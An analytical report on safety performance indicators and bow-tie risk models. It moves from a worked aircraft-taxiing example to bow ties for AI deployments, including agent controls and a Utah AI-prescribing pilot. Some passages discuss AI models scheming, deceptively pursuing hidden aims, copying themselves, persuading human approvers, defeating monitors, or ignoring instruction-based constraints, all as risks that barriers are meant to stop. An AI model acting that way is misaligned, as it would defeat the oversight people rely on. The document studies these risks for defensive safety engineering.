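The last of these fits Buncefield, where the gauge kept sticking after supervisors freed it. So does their meta-SPI for violations whose cause nobody can find. The meta-SPI for coverage is less helpful because it gives no warning until after a loss. Ratiu and colleagues have an earlier version, which looks for violations of higher-level claims, such as a rise in near misses, that no lower-level SPI gave warning of. They describe all this as initial work and have not yet validated the meta-SPIs.

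The pattern also does not specify which claims should have SPIs. A safety case for a vehicle is so large that engineers can monitor only some of its claims. Laxman, Jiby and colleagues (2025) know of no widely used standard method for specifying SPIs. *From Uncertainty Representation to Safety Performance Monitoring for Operational Safety Assurance* proposes one that starts from experts' doubts about individual claims. A bow tie offers a different starting point because it already shows which barriers and events the risk depends on.

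### Reading the bow tie from right to left

Aviation already uses bow ties this way. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *How to develop a bowtie risk assessment model* recommends setting safety performance indicators (SPIs) that measure how well each control on the diagram prevents an undesirable outcome. This guidance connects indicators to barriers but leaves readers to work out how barriers connect to claims.

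Ewen Denney and Ganesh Pai of NASA's Ames Research Center supplied the missing connection. With a colleague, they had used bow ties in a safety case for flying several small drones beyond their pilots' sight over sparsely populated land, and the US aviation regulator approved the flights. *Model-driven Development of Safety Architectures*, by Denney, Pai and Whiteside, describes how they combined the bow ties for these flights into a single model, called a safety architecture. Each barrier or event exists only once in the model, however many diagrams show it. For Tank 912, such a model would contain one gauge barrier and one switch barrier, although a bow tie draws each of them on two lines.

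Denney and Pai (2024), in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, use the example of an aircraft that steers itself along a runway. A neural network estimates the aircraft's position from camera images. The top event is that the aircraft strays too far from the centreline, and the consequence is that it runs off the side of the runway. One threat is that the centreline markings are obscured. A preventive barrier called perception failover should then disengage the neural network, and emergency braking is the recovery barrier.

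Reading this diagram from right to left gives the safety argument. It starts with the consequence, because the main claim is that the risk of an overrun is acceptable. That claim holds if the events that lead to an overrun are under control. These events are under control if every barrier works as well as assumed in the safety case and every cause is as rare as assumed. The same reasoning applies to each earlier event, back to the threats on the far left. The diagram shows no causes for the threats, so the argument ends there with evidence for how often they occur.

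The result is that the risk from the consequences is acceptable if the barriers work and the events are as rare as assumed. Indicators measure whether these conditions hold, so they attach to claims about how well the barriers work and how often the events occur. The table shows how this works for the aircraft.

| Element of the bow tie | Claim | Possible indicator |
|---|---|---|
| Consequence | The risk of running off the side of the runway is acceptable | Number of overruns |
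| Recovery barrier | Emergency braking keeps a straying aircraft on the runway | Number of times braking fails to do so |
| Top event | The aircraft rarely strays too far from the centreline | Number of times it exceeds the permitted distance |
| Preventive barrier | The aircraft disengages the neural network when it should | Number of failed disengagements |
| Threat | The markings are obscured no more often than assumed | Number of taxi operations with obscured markings |

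Each of these counts needs a threshold and an exposure, which is the amount of operation the count covers. Unlike Koopman and Kane, Denney and Pai include exposure in their definition of an indicator. For overruns, they suggest a threshold of one in a million taxi operations. Stating the exposure solves part of the fleet problem, because everyone knows in advance how much driving or taxiing a count refers to, but chance still affects the count.

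The outlined argument also needs a claim that it does not list, that the barriers fail independently. Suppose two barriers on one line each fail in one demand out of ten. Both will fail together in one demand out of a hundred if their failures are independent, but in one out of ten if they always fail on the same occasions. Each barrier's own indicator would look identical in the two cases, although the risk differs by a factor of ten. To detect the difference, an operator has to add a claim about independence and count how often both barriers fail together.

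### Keeping the indicators and the argument consistent

An operator may have hundreds of measurements, and both the measurements and the safety case change over time. Denney and Pai organise the measurements into a "safety measurement basis" with three levels. Measures are what people or instruments observe directly, such as the aircraft's distance from the centreline. Metrics are calculated from measures, such as the number of times that distance was too great. Indicators add a threshold and an exposure to a metric. The safety measurement basis also links the indicators to the parts of the safety case they concern.

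To test whether the indicators fit the argument, Denney and Pai define two mappings. F takes an argument and extracts its indicators. G takes a set of indicators and places them in a skeleton argument of the right-to-left form. They require that

*F, then G ≤ I* and *G, then F = I*

where *I* leaves its input unchanged, and "≤" means that one argument is a less detailed version of another. So if engineers extract the indicators from an argument and build a skeleton from them, the original argument must already contain that skeleton. It may contain more, such as the reasons for trusting a particular test. If they start with the indicators instead, build the skeleton and extract the indicators again, they must get back exactly the set they started with.

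An orphan indicator, one that belongs to no claim, fails this test. If a fuel depot included its lost-time injury rate, the measure that IChemE warns against, G could not assign it to any claim, and it would be lost in the mapping back.

The opposite fault is a claim that could have an indicator but has none. Google DeepMind, an AI developer, wrote a safety case arguing that a model cannot scheme, meaning pursue hidden aims while deceiving its overseers. Suppose a developer supports such a claim with tests of one version of a model. A newer version, or the same version with new tools, might be capable enough to make the claim false without any reading getting worse. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) warns that a safety case "degrades silently" if nobody has defined how to keep it valid. It recommends stating in advance the model versions, deployment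 settings and capability levels for which the case holds. If the argument included those limits, F would call for an indicator that tracks them.

The mappings check only whether the indicators match the argument, so they would miss a wrong threshold that appears in both. Denney and Pai also leave out changes to the safety architecture, such as replacing a barrier, which is a significant gap for systems whose developers often update their models. Good readings from an old model may be weak evidence about its successor's safety. UL 4600 partly addresses this by requiring developers to record which version of a component their SPI data came from and to consider whether a software update requires new SPIs. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) also recommends that field data be traceable to system versions.

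Denney and Pai have built a preliminary version of the measurement basis into AdvoCATE, their software for writing safety cases. AdvoCATE imports data as they arrive and shows each indicator in green or red beside the barrier, event or claim it concerns. The mappings are still an outline of a formal theory, and the taxiing example is an illustration, so neither is evidence that the method improves safety in operation.

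### Could indicators do without the bow tie?

Koopman and Kane's definition does not require a bow tie. Ratiu et al. and Laxman et al. both attach SPIs directly to claims. This approach can also cover claims that do not belong on a threat line, such as that the training data are representative or that the company has a good safety culture.

Herd and Heinemann's method is the best reason to do without the diagram, because it measures how much confidence in a claim has changed. They give each claim scores for belief, disbelief and uncertainty that add up to one. In their example, a model that detects traffic cones at roadworks found 2,334 cones in tests and missed 106, which gives a belief of about 0.96 and a disbelief of about 0.04. They then add some uncertainty in case the test data were flawed.

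During simulated driving, an image counts as a violation if the model misses at least half of the cones within range. The method updates the three numbers after every ten images. Images without violations raise belief in the claim gradually. A violation lowers it at once, and the method adds a penalty to the drop that simple counting would give. In one simulated scene, the model missed several cones, probably because some were hidden, and belief fell and then slowly recovered.

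Denney and Pai object that approaches based on the argument alone leave the change in risk "implicit". They wrote this before Herd and Heinemann published their method, but the objection applies to it too. A fall in belief from 0.96 to 0.80 shows that the cone detector has become less trustworthy. The effect on the chance of a crash depends on how often the vehicle meets roadworks and whether another sensor would detect the cones, and a bow tie with probabilities can include both factors.

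*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) explains that UL 4600 judges safety by the overall risk of the vehicle and highly recommends adding up the separate risks. Claims marked only as true or false don't provide the risk values needed for that sum.

The estimate of risk comes from the probabilities behind the diagram, and a fault tree joined to an event tree could supply them too, so the reply does not show that the diagram has to be a bow tie. The bow tie's advantage is that its barriers and events appear in both the argument and the calculation. Denney and colleagues calculate the remaining risk from left to right, starting with the threats, so a bad indicator reading that weakens a claim also changes a specific number in the calculation. Denney and Pai acknowledge that people may reasonably doubt such calculations when the events are very rare.

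An operator can use both approaches. Denney and Pai allow indicators to attach to assumptions, requirements and evidence as well as to barriers and events, and Herd and Heinemann describe the two methods as complementary. But the operator should keep the resulting numbers separate. Herd and Heinemann deliberately make belief fall sharply after a violation, which is useful for prompting an investigation, but using that belief as the probability that a barrier works would exaggerate the risk.

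Denney and Pai's aircraft example shows how a claim can fail without making the operation unacceptable. They suppose an operator lets the neural network stay engaged for longer than the safety case permits, so that aircraft can clear the runway sooner. Perception failover then misses its target, so the claim about it is false. The estimated chance of an overrun rises by about half but remains in the risk category the regulator approved.

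## How does a barrier's record change the estimated risk?

That rise of about half follows from just ten taxi operations, in a calculation Denney and Pai work through with illustrative numbers. The example shows how a bow tie converts a bad reading into a change in estimated risk, and how much that change depends on what the operator counts.

### The baseline

In the example, the aircraft taxis at 25 knots along a wet runway at dusk, with poor visibility and no crosswind. The two threats that could take it too far from the centreline are a fault in the steering controller and markings that the camera cannot detect. The preventive barriers are runtime monitoring, controller failover, redundancy and perception failover, which disengages the neural network. The only recovery barrier is emergency braking.

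The target of one overrun per million taxi operations covers all conditions. Denney and Pai suppose that a tenth of operations take place in the wet, dim conditions described above, and convert the target into an indicator of at most one overrun per 100,000 of those operations. Reaching that limit would use up the whole allowance, so taxiing in all other conditions would have to cause no overruns.

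For one line of the diagram, Denney and colleagues calculate the risk like this:

*Chance of the consequence = chance of the threat × chance that the first barrier fails × chance that the next barrier fails, and so on*

Where lines meet, the calculation adds their results and subtracts the overlap, so that an operation in which both threats get through counts only once. Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the barriers fail independently. Only dangerous failures affect a barrier's integrity. For example, if perception failover disengages the network needlessly, the barrier is less reliable but its integrity does not change.

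Denney and Pai assume that each threat arises in 5% of operations and calculate a baseline of 1.5998 overruns per 100,000 operations, which is a low risk on their grid of probability and severity categories. They assume that this baseline meets the target, but it exceeds the one overrun per 100,000 operations that their indicator allows. The mismatch matters little in an illustration, but in a real safety case it would mean that the operation had missed its target before any barrier weakened.

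### Ten operations later

During development, perception failover worked in 24 of 32 flight tests, or 75%. To show how uncertain that rate is, Denney and Pai describe the barrier's integrity with a beta distribution, a curve that gives the plausibility of each value between 0 and 1. They use the numbers of successes and failures as its two parameters. Beta(24, 8) has a mean of 0.75, and 95% of its probability lies between about 0.59 and 0.88.

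Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities when new evidence arrives, then requires only addition:

*Beta(successes, failures) becomes Beta(successes + new successes, failures + new failures)*

Statisticians call this beta-binomial updating. The distribution before the new evidence is the prior, and the one after it is the posterior.

Once the operator lets perception failover act later, the barrier misses its original requirement in four of ten operations. Denney and Pai insist on judging each operation against the original requirement. If the operator relaxed the indicator together with the barrier, the readings would not show the change. The six successes and four failures update the estimate to Beta(30, 12), which has a mean of 30/42, or 0.714.

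Denney and Pai also treat the failures as evidence about the threat, reasoning that something must have obscured the markings on those four occasions. This changes their prior for obscured markings from Beta(10, 190), with a mean of 5%, to Beta(14, 196), with a mean of 6.7%. Using the updated means for both the barrier and the threat raises the estimate to 2.386 overruns per 100,000 operations.

Dividing the new estimate by the baseline gives a risk ratio of 2.386/1.5998, or 1.49. A ratio above 1 means the risk has increased. An operator who looked only at the risk category would not notice the change.

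### Practical drift

Suppose the operator also lets emergency braking act later than the safety case specifies. Denney and Pai put its integrity after this change at about 0.96. The table shows the effect of both changes.

| | Baseline | Perception failover relaxed | Emergency braking relaxed too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrity of perception failover | 0.75 | 0.714 | 0.714 |
| Chance that the markings are obscured | 5% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
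| Overruns per 100,000 operations | 1.6 | 2.4 | 24 |
| Risk ratio | 1 | 1.49 | About 15 |

The rate in the last column, 24 overruns per 100,000 operations, exceeds the target, but the operator may not have seen an accident. At that rate, there is a 79% chance of completing 1,000 operations without an overrun.

Practical drift is a gradual loosening of safety measures in operation that raises risk before any accident shows it. Denney and Pai stress that the people responsible are not trying to subvert safety. They notice the benefit of each change, such as a runway that clears sooner, but not the lost safety margin. Denney and Pai compare drift to keeping up with traffic that is over the speed limit, which is not always unsafe but is generally riskier. To detect drift, they suggest calculating the risk ratio at regular intervals and fitting a line to the results. An upward slope would show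 that risk is rising, and how fast.

The table also shows why an operator should not compare barriers by integrity alone. Braking's integrity of 0.96 is much higher than perception failover's 0.714, but relaxing the brakes raised the estimated risk far more than the change in perception failover did. The tenfold increase in risk implies that braking's integrity was previously about 0.996, so its failures became ten times as frequent, while failures of perception failover became only 1.14 times as frequent.

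Weakening in a strong barrier also takes a long time to detect. If emergency braking fails on 4% of demands and there are 24 overruns per 100,000 operations, the aircraft needs emergency braking about once in 170 operations. The operator would have to wait for about 75 demands, or roughly 12,500 operations in these conditions, to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

### False alarms

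Denney and Pai do not test their example, but their numbers are sufficient to do so. The calculations below are additions to their paper.

Their indicator for perception failover allows at most two failures in ten operations. They derive this limit by requiring an integrity at least one standard deviation above the tested mean, which gives a range from 0.8254 to 1. But eight successes in ten is 0.80, which is below that range, and at least nine successes are needed to fall within it.

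A bigger problem is that the indicator is stricter than the safety case, which assumes an integrity of 0.75. A barrier that worked exactly that well would still fail three or more times in ten demands about 47% of the time, and each of those readings would be a false alarm. The table compares this threshold with two others.

| Alarm if there are | Chance of an alarm if integrity is still 0.75 | Chance of an alarm if integrity has fallen to 0.60 |
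|---|---|---|
| More than 2 failures in 10 demands | 47% | 83% |
| More than 4 failures in 10 demands | 8% | 37% |
| More than 32 failures in 100 demands | 5% | 94% |

With only ten demands, a threshold that avoids false alarms also misses most real deterioration. A hundred demands allow a threshold that usually avoids both errors, but they take longer to collect. An operator should therefore calculate both error rates before choosing a threshold.

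Herd and Heinemann acknowledge that the thresholds in their method may need extensive tuning. They suggest responding only when a drop in confidence lasts for a set time or number of observations. This would prevent some false alarms but also delay the response to a barrier that had failed.

### Demands and operations

*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) explains that different systems need different measures of failure. A failure rate suits a system that continuously controls something dangerous, such as the neural network. The probability of failure on demand suits a safety system that acts only when another system has a problem, such as perception failover.

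Denney and Pai treat all ten operations as demands on perception failover and count six successes. But when they update their estimate for the threat, they assume that the threat arose in only four operations, and the barrier failed in all four. The other six operations therefore placed no demand on the barrier. Counting four demands gives Beta(24, 12), with a mean success probability of 0.667 instead of 0.714. If the rest of the calculation stays the same, the risk ratio rises from 1.49 to about 1.7.

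The choice also changes how alarming the record looks. A barrier with an integrity of 0.75 would fail at least four times in ten demands about 22% of the time, so that result could easily be bad luck. It would fail four times in four demands only about 0.4% of the time, so that record would justify an immediate investigation.

A bow tie needs the chance that the barrier acts when the threat is present. Counting all ten operations, with the other six as correct decisions to do nothing, would instead measure how often the barrier is right overall. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, count this way, including a vehicle safety monitor's decisions to let the vehicle carry on. In a bow tie, the overall figure would make the estimated risk too low. It is higher when the threat is rare, and the bow tie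 also multiplies by the chance of the threat, so the threat's rarity would count twice.

### What the ratio of 1.49 measures

The ratio of 1.49 comes mostly from the threat, obscured markings, although Denney and Pai present it as the effect of relaxing perception failover. The chance of obscured markings rose by a factor of 1.33, while the barrier's chance of failure rose by a factor of 1.14, from 0.25 to 0.286. The product of these factors is 1.52, and the overall ratio is slightly lower because the controller-fault line did not change.

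Elsewhere in the paper, Denney and Pai distinguish practical drift, which comes from changes inside the system, from changes in the operating environment. By that definition, less than a third of the increase is practical drift. Restoring the original setting of perception failover would therefore leave most of the extra risk.

The threat estimate also barely responds to surprising evidence. If the markings were obscured in 5% of operations, a set of ten operations would include four or more obscured cases only about once in a thousand times. Seeing four in ten should therefore make the operator doubt the 5% figure, but the estimate rises only to 6.7% because the prior carries as much weight as 200 operations.

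The estimate for the barrier has a similar problem. Beta-binomial updating assumes that tests and operations measure the same fixed probability, but the operator relaxed the barrier after the tests. By Denney and Pai's count, the relaxed barrier worked six times in ten, an integrity of 0.60. Including the 32 older tests raises the estimate to 0.714. After a deliberate change, an operator should give old results less weight or restart the estimate.

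The ratio has no margin of error because Denney and Pai's software passes only the means through the bow tie and leaves out their uncertainty. For perception failover, the posterior puts 95% of the probability between about 0.57 and 0.84, which overlaps heavily with the range before deployment. Denney and Pai plan to include this uncertainty in a later version.

### When no accident has happened

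Counting overruns would avoid all these choices, but overruns are too rare. Dividing failures by operations gives zero if there has been no failure, which is probably optimistic. Statisticians therefore calculate the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record. If each operation has a chance *p* of an overrun, the chance of *n* clean operations in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the upper limit at 95% confidence:

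*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n*

To support a claim of one overrun per million operations, the operator therefore needs about three million operations without an overrun. At 1,000 taxi operations a day, that would take more than eight years, during which nobody could significantly change the system. If one overrun occurred, the operator would need about 4.7 million operations.

The same arithmetic applies to cars. Strigini (2021) cites a calculation by the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, that autonomous vehicles would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show that they are about as safe as human drivers. A hundred vehicles driving continuously at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

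Engineers have known about this problem for decades. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, concluded that statistical methods cannot establish the reliability of such software without impractical amounts of testing. Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion, but argued that very strict targets still make sense. Even if a critical aircraft system fails only once in a billion hours on average, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

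A bow tie partly avoids the problem because operators can measure its barriers separately. Tens or hundreds of demands are enough to roughly estimate an integrity of 0.75 or 0.96, and several such barriers together can make an overrun very rare. The very low estimate of overrun frequency then depends on the assumption that the barriers fail independently.

### Relative risk

Denney and Pai offer the risk ratio as a step towards answering doubts about absolute estimates for rare events. An error that changes both estimates by the same factor cancels out when one is divided by the other. For example, if emergency braking fails twice as often as the safety case assumes, the baseline and the new estimate both double, and the ratio is still 1.49.

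Errors that affect only the update, such as counting six operations in which the barrier was not needed, do not cancel in the ratio. The ratio also does not show whether the baseline was acceptable. An operator could keep the ratio at 1 for years while missing the target, as this aircraft would at 1.6 overruns per 100,000 operations.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

Conservative Bayesian inference deals with absolute risk. Denney and Pai mention the method but have not yet explored how to use it with a bow tie. Ordinary Bayesian updating needs a complete prior, which people often choose for mathematical convenience. When failures are rare, there are too few data to correct a bad choice. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) ask assessors only for beliefs they can defend, such as 90% confidence that the system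 meets its engineering goal. Conservative Bayesian inference then considers every prior that fits those beliefs and uses the one that gives the least confidence in the claim.

Suppose assessors have confidence θ that the failure rate is no higher than a goal ε, and want to claim that it is no higher than a looser limit *p*. After *n* operations without failure, the lowest confidence they can have in the claim is:

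*θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]*

In the worst case, a system that meets the goal only just meets it, and a system that breaks the limit only just breaks it. These two possibilities are the hardest to tell apart using a clean record.

Zhao and colleagues applied this to the claim that autonomous vehicles are as safe as human drivers. With 90% prior confidence that the vehicles are a hundred times safer, the claim required 69 million fatality-free miles instead of 275 million. With 10% prior confidence, it required 476 million. For the taxiing aircraft, with a goal of one overrun per 100 million operations, the formula requires about 750,000 clean operations for 90% prior confidence and about 5.2 million for 10%. No clean record, however long, can support a claim stricter than the goal.

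The method therefore reduces testing only if there are good grounds for confidence beforehand. Zhao and colleagues expect these grounds to come from relatively simple safety subsystems that do not use machine learning, because engineers can verify them by conventional methods. Emergency braking could be such a subsystem.

The method also depends on detailed records. Salako and Muhammad studied a monitor that can fail either by missing a danger or by intervening needlessly. They calculated how many more clean decisions the monitor would need to restore 95% confidence after a long clean run and one failure. In one case, assessors who knew the kind of failure needed about a thousand times as many clean decisions as assessors who knew only that the monitor had failed. The second group was far too optimistic even though it used a conservative method. The log for perception failover should therefore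 record needless disengagements separately from missed ones.

Salako and Muhammad also found that if successive results may not be independent, confidence rises at first with each clean result but eventually falls, because a very long clean run may only mean that conditions have stayed easy. A clean record from a dry summer, for instance, would provide little evidence about taxiing on wet runways.

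An operator can sometimes use part of a record as evidence under new conditions. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes (2026)* gives the example of a vehicle that has completed 200 driving scenarios without failure in a new setting. Confidence in its safety is 0.844 on that evidence alone, and about 0.899 if the vehicle also completed 1,000 scenarios without failure in its old setting. Further experience in the old setting adds very little, because the assessors' prior beliefs limit how much it can count.

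Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, suggest that operators estimate the chance of getting through a limited future period without an accident, which is a more modest aim than proving a tiny failure rate. If assessors are 90% confident that a system has no dangerous design faults, they can be about 94% confident, after any period of accident-free operation, that a further period five times as long will also be accident-free. For example, 1,000 accident-free operations would support that confidence in the next 5,000.

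A growing fleet uses up that allowance faster. If a manufacturer adds vehicles at a constant rate, one clean year supports the same confidence for only about another year and a half instead of five. Most of the confidence comes from the initial 90% belief, and nobody could start with that belief about perception failover, which failed eight of its 32 tests.

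## What does a bow tie look like for an AI deployment?

Denney and Pai's aircraft has a single task, so its threats and barriers fit on one page. Many AI models can do thousands of tasks, and the published bow ties for them are much rougher. None of the examples below attaches an indicator to a barrier, and many of their barriers would fail the process-safety rules, which require a barrier to be effective, independent and auditable. A bow tie is easier to draw for a deployment with a narrow task, such as prescribing acne treatments.

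### Bow ties for dangerous models

*Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023) recommends bow ties to companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs at least as well as people on a wide variety of cognitive tasks. It gives two examples. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin et al., 2024) includes another in a catalogue for people who write safety standards. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos et al., 2025) sketches a bow tie for loss of control in a table of risk-analysis techniques.

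| Source | Top event | Threats | Preventive barriers | Recovery barriers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koessler and Schuett | A model copies itself during or just after training | The model has access to training software or extra hardware, or persuades people to provide it | Access barriers for the model and for people, such as an air gap or approval by several people | Physical access controls, automatic detection of copies, incident response plans |
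| Koessler and Schuett | Users bypass the limit on how many requests they can send to a model | Multiple accounts, stolen access keys, one key on several devices | Authentication, limits per internet address, limits on devices per key | Automatic alerts, human review, suspension of accounts |
| Gipiškis and colleagues | A model provides information on how to make bioweapons | Dangerous training data, no fine-tuning (further training that shapes behaviour) before release | Filtering of training data, red teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave) | Customer identity checks, censoring of outputs |
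| Touzet and colleagues | People lose effective control of a powerful AI agent | New capabilities emerge, the AI rapidly improves itself, or it hides its real aims | Red teaming, limits on computing power, tools for examining the model's inner workings | International shutdown protocols, human oversight, planned incident response |

Some of these barriers come close to meeting the rules. An air gap, which keeps the training computers off outside networks, can on its own stop a model from reaching other hardware, and an inspector can check that it is in place. Approval by several people is weaker if the threat is that the model persuades people to help it. The model might persuade the approvers too, so the barrier would not be independent of the threat it is supposed to stop.

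Red teaming is not a barrier under these rules. A red team may discover that a model gives out weapons information, but somebody then has to retrain the model or withhold it. The exercise resembles a valve test, which shows whether a barrier works. Tools for examining a model's inner workings might detect deception, but they aren't barriers on their own either, because an active barrier must also include a decision about how to respond and the response itself.

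Other entries are only parts of a barrier. The three recovery measures against bypassed request limits make one complete barrier, because an alert detects unusual use, a reviewer decides whether it is abuse, and a suspension stops it. Counting them as three barriers would repeat the drilling contractor's mistake of overestimating how many barriers it had.

Gipiškis and colleagues place two barriers to the right of the top event that belong on the left. Censoring an output can keep weapons information from reaching a user, but it cannot withdraw information the user has already read. Identity checks also act mainly before the top event, by keeping some people from using the model. They could help police trace a user afterwards, but only if someone noticed what the user had learned. Moving both barriers to the left leaves the right side empty, which shows that the developer has nothing in place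 once a user has the information.

Loss of control raises a similar difficulty as a top event. Once people have lost effective control of an AI agent, human oversight cannot serve as a recovery barrier. Touzet and colleagues would need an earlier top event, such as an agent acting outside its permissions, to put oversight on the right side of the bow tie.

If the concern is that a model will give out weapons information, the threat is someone asking for it, and fine-tuning is a barrier that may make the model refuse. A lack of fine-tuning is not a threat, because it does not cause the model to give out the information. The distinction matters for indicators because a developer can count dangerous requests, each of which is a demand on the barriers, whereas a lack of fine-tuning is not an event to count.

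Touzet and colleagues leave indicators of risks and controls to future work, but they explain why the measurements that developers already publish cannot fill the gap. Most are scores of a model's capabilities, which describe a source of risk without showing how likely harm is. On a bow tie, such a score would give some information about the hazard or a threat, but none about whether the barriers work.

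Koessler and Schuett see further limits. A bow tie leaves out interactions between causes, so it is better for analysing a bypassed request limit than competition between AI companies. It may also only record what people already know. And a company would have to protect some of its diagrams, because they would show an attacker where the barriers are.

### Putting numbers on loss of control

A preprint posted in June 2026 assigns probabilities to a loss-of-control bow tie with six threats and six consequences, covering the years to 2070. It multiplies the probabilities along each threat line, as in the taxiing example, and sums the six results. For example, it assigns a 20% probability to deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' aims while pursuing others. The three barriers on that line fail with probabilities of 60%, 50% and 45%, so the line contributes 0.20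 × 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.45, or 2.7%. The median estimate for all six lines is a 12.8% chance of losing control, with a 90% range from 11.3% to 14.4%.

That range is far too narrow. The inputs come from published expert opinion, and according to the preprint's notes, many are inferred from sources that give no such figure. The calculation also assumes that barriers fail independently. The barriers against deceptive alignment are training the model to accept correction, monitoring it, and techniques for aligning very capable models. A model that could deceive its developers might defeat all three in the same way. The chance that they all fail would then be as high as 45%, not 13.5%, and the total would rise to about 19%.

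The preprint also reports an expected severity of 1.85 on a scale from 1 to 10 as evidence that the recovery barriers would work well after a loss of control. But its formula already multiplies the severity by the 12.8% chance of losing control. Without that factor, the same inputs give a score of about 14, which is above the scale's maximum because the formula adds up all six consequences.

It would be hard to attach indicators to this diagram. One of its barriers is "international governance frameworks", with a 55% chance of failing on demand. Nobody has defined what counts as a demand on a governance framework, so nobody could use operating records to confirm or correct the figure.

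### Bow ties by people who build AI agents

In *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) asked 35 developers from different product teams at IBM to fill in bow ties for their own products. Each developer worked on an AI agent (a system that uses tools and takes several steps to pursue a user's goal) in areas such as customer support and information technology. In an interview of about an hour, each chose one risk that their team had tried to reduce, put it in the centre of a diagram, and added causes, consequences and controls.

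Lee and colleagues then grouped the controls. The table lists the main groups and how many developers described each one. In the last column, this report applies the process-safety rules, which the interviewers did not apply.

| Control | Developers (of 35) | Is it a barrier? |
|---|---|---|
| Predetermined actions or restricted outputs | 15 | Yes, if software enforces the restriction |
| Validation of the agent's work, often by another model | 14 | Yes, if a failed check blocks the action |
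| Traces, notices and source references for users | 13 | Not alone, because a user has to notice the problem and act |
| Filtering of data that enters or leaves the agent | 11 | Yes, if the filter removes or blocks the data |
| Limits on which data and tools the agent can use | 9 | Yes, if the limits are outside the model |
| Approval or revision by a user | 7 | Yes, if the agent has to wait for an answer |
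| Time or budget limits | 3 | Yes, against an agent that runs for too long |

Developers also relied on ordinary engineering practices such as code review, testing and careful choice of the underlying model. Most of these are degradation controls rather than barriers.

How well a limit on data or tools works as a barrier depends on where it is implemented. One developer's team did not want its agent to pass confidential sales data to Google Search, so the agent was not allowed to use the two together. This rule is an engineered barrier if separate software blocks the combination. If it is only a sentence in the agent's instructions, it relies on the agent to obey, so it cannot be an independent barrier against an agent that ignores instructions. Eight developers named violation of such instructions as a risk in its own right, and one of them said that "the constraints [to the agent] are not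 really constraints."

Seventeen developers also worried that their controls behaved inconsistently, often because the controls were themselves language models. Thirteen said that mature controls for agents did not yet exist. One developer, whose team had used a disclaimer as a control, called it "a crappy solution". Some tools had no backup, and some actions could not be undone, which removes an obvious recovery barrier.

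Ten developers also struggled to assess risks, in some cases because nobody could say what a correct answer would be. Lee and colleagues found that developers lacked ways to check whether a control worked after deployment. The closest thing to a safety performance indicator (SPI) in the interviews was one developer's rule that an IT agent must perform above 80%, because below that level it would harm the system it was meant to help. The rule has a metric and a threshold, but it concerns the agent's overall performance, so if the figure fell to 75%, the team would not know which barrier had weakened.

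Even a good indicator needs someone who can respond to it. Fifteen developers described limited ownership of risks that came from other teams' components or seemed to be outside their job. One agent depended on a tool with a security vulnerability that the tool's team did not consider a priority. Twelve developers also said that safety controls could make an agent less useful, which creates pressure to loosen the controls and makes practical drift more likely.

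All 35 developers worked for one company and described their own practices, so the counts do not show how common these controls are elsewhere. Lee and colleagues recruited people with experience of addressing risks in agents, so the gaps are probably at least as large among developers without it.

### Prescribing acne treatments in Utah

In October 2026, Nolla Health began a pilot in Utah in which an AI prescribes acne treatments. The AI evaluates a patient's symptoms and recommends a medicine without an in-person visit to a doctor, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*. The task is narrow, people can check the AI's decisions against a physician's, and the public documents describe some of the safeguards.

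Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, describes the most important ones. The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments, which patients apply to the skin. Physicians approve every prescription for the first 100 patients, review decisions after the fact until the 500th patient, and then check a weekly sample.

The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) adds legal duties for the 12-month pilot. Nolla must follow an agreed safety protocol, have an effective plan to monitor and minimise risks, report to the state, and supply data for statistical validation. It may not use its terms of service to escape liability for harm from the AI's outputs. These duties give the company reasons to keep its barriers working, but none of them can stop an unsuitable prescription, so they do not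 belong on the main lines of a bow tie.

The bow tie below is illustrative. The list of treatments and the three stages of physician review are documented. The threats, the other barriers and all the failure rates are assumptions, not estimates of how well Nolla's system performs.

The hazard is prescribing medicine without a physical examination, and the top event is that the system issues an unsuitable prescription. One threat is a condition that looks like acne but needs a different treatment. Another is a pregnancy or allergy that rules out one of the medicines on the list. The consequences include an allergic reaction, harm to a pregnancy, and a delay in diagnosing the real condition.

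The threats start from the patient's condition, not from a mistake by the AI. This makes the AI's assessment a barrier that should turn unsuitable patients away, and it gives the operator something to count. If "the AI makes a mistake" were listed as a threat, the assessment could not be a barrier, because a barrier must not depend on the threat.

### One physician, three positions

The physician's position on the diagram changes during the pilot, but the job of comparing a patient's details with a proposed treatment stays much the same.

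| Patients | Physician's check | Place on the bow tie | 95% upper limit on unsuitable prescriptions if the physician finds none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | Approves each prescription before it is issued | Preventive barrier | About 3% after 100 |
| 101 to 500 | Reviews each decision afterwards | Recovery barrier | About 0.6% after 500 |
| 501 onwards | Checks a weekly sample | Recovery barrier for patients in the sample, and no barrier for the rest | Falls slowly, depending on the sample size |

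Approval is a preventive barrier because a physician who rejects a proposal stops the top event. Review after the fact can only limit the harm, and only if the physician reaches the patient soon enough. With a same-day review, the physician might reach the patient before they collect the medicine, but three weeks later the patient might have used up the tube.

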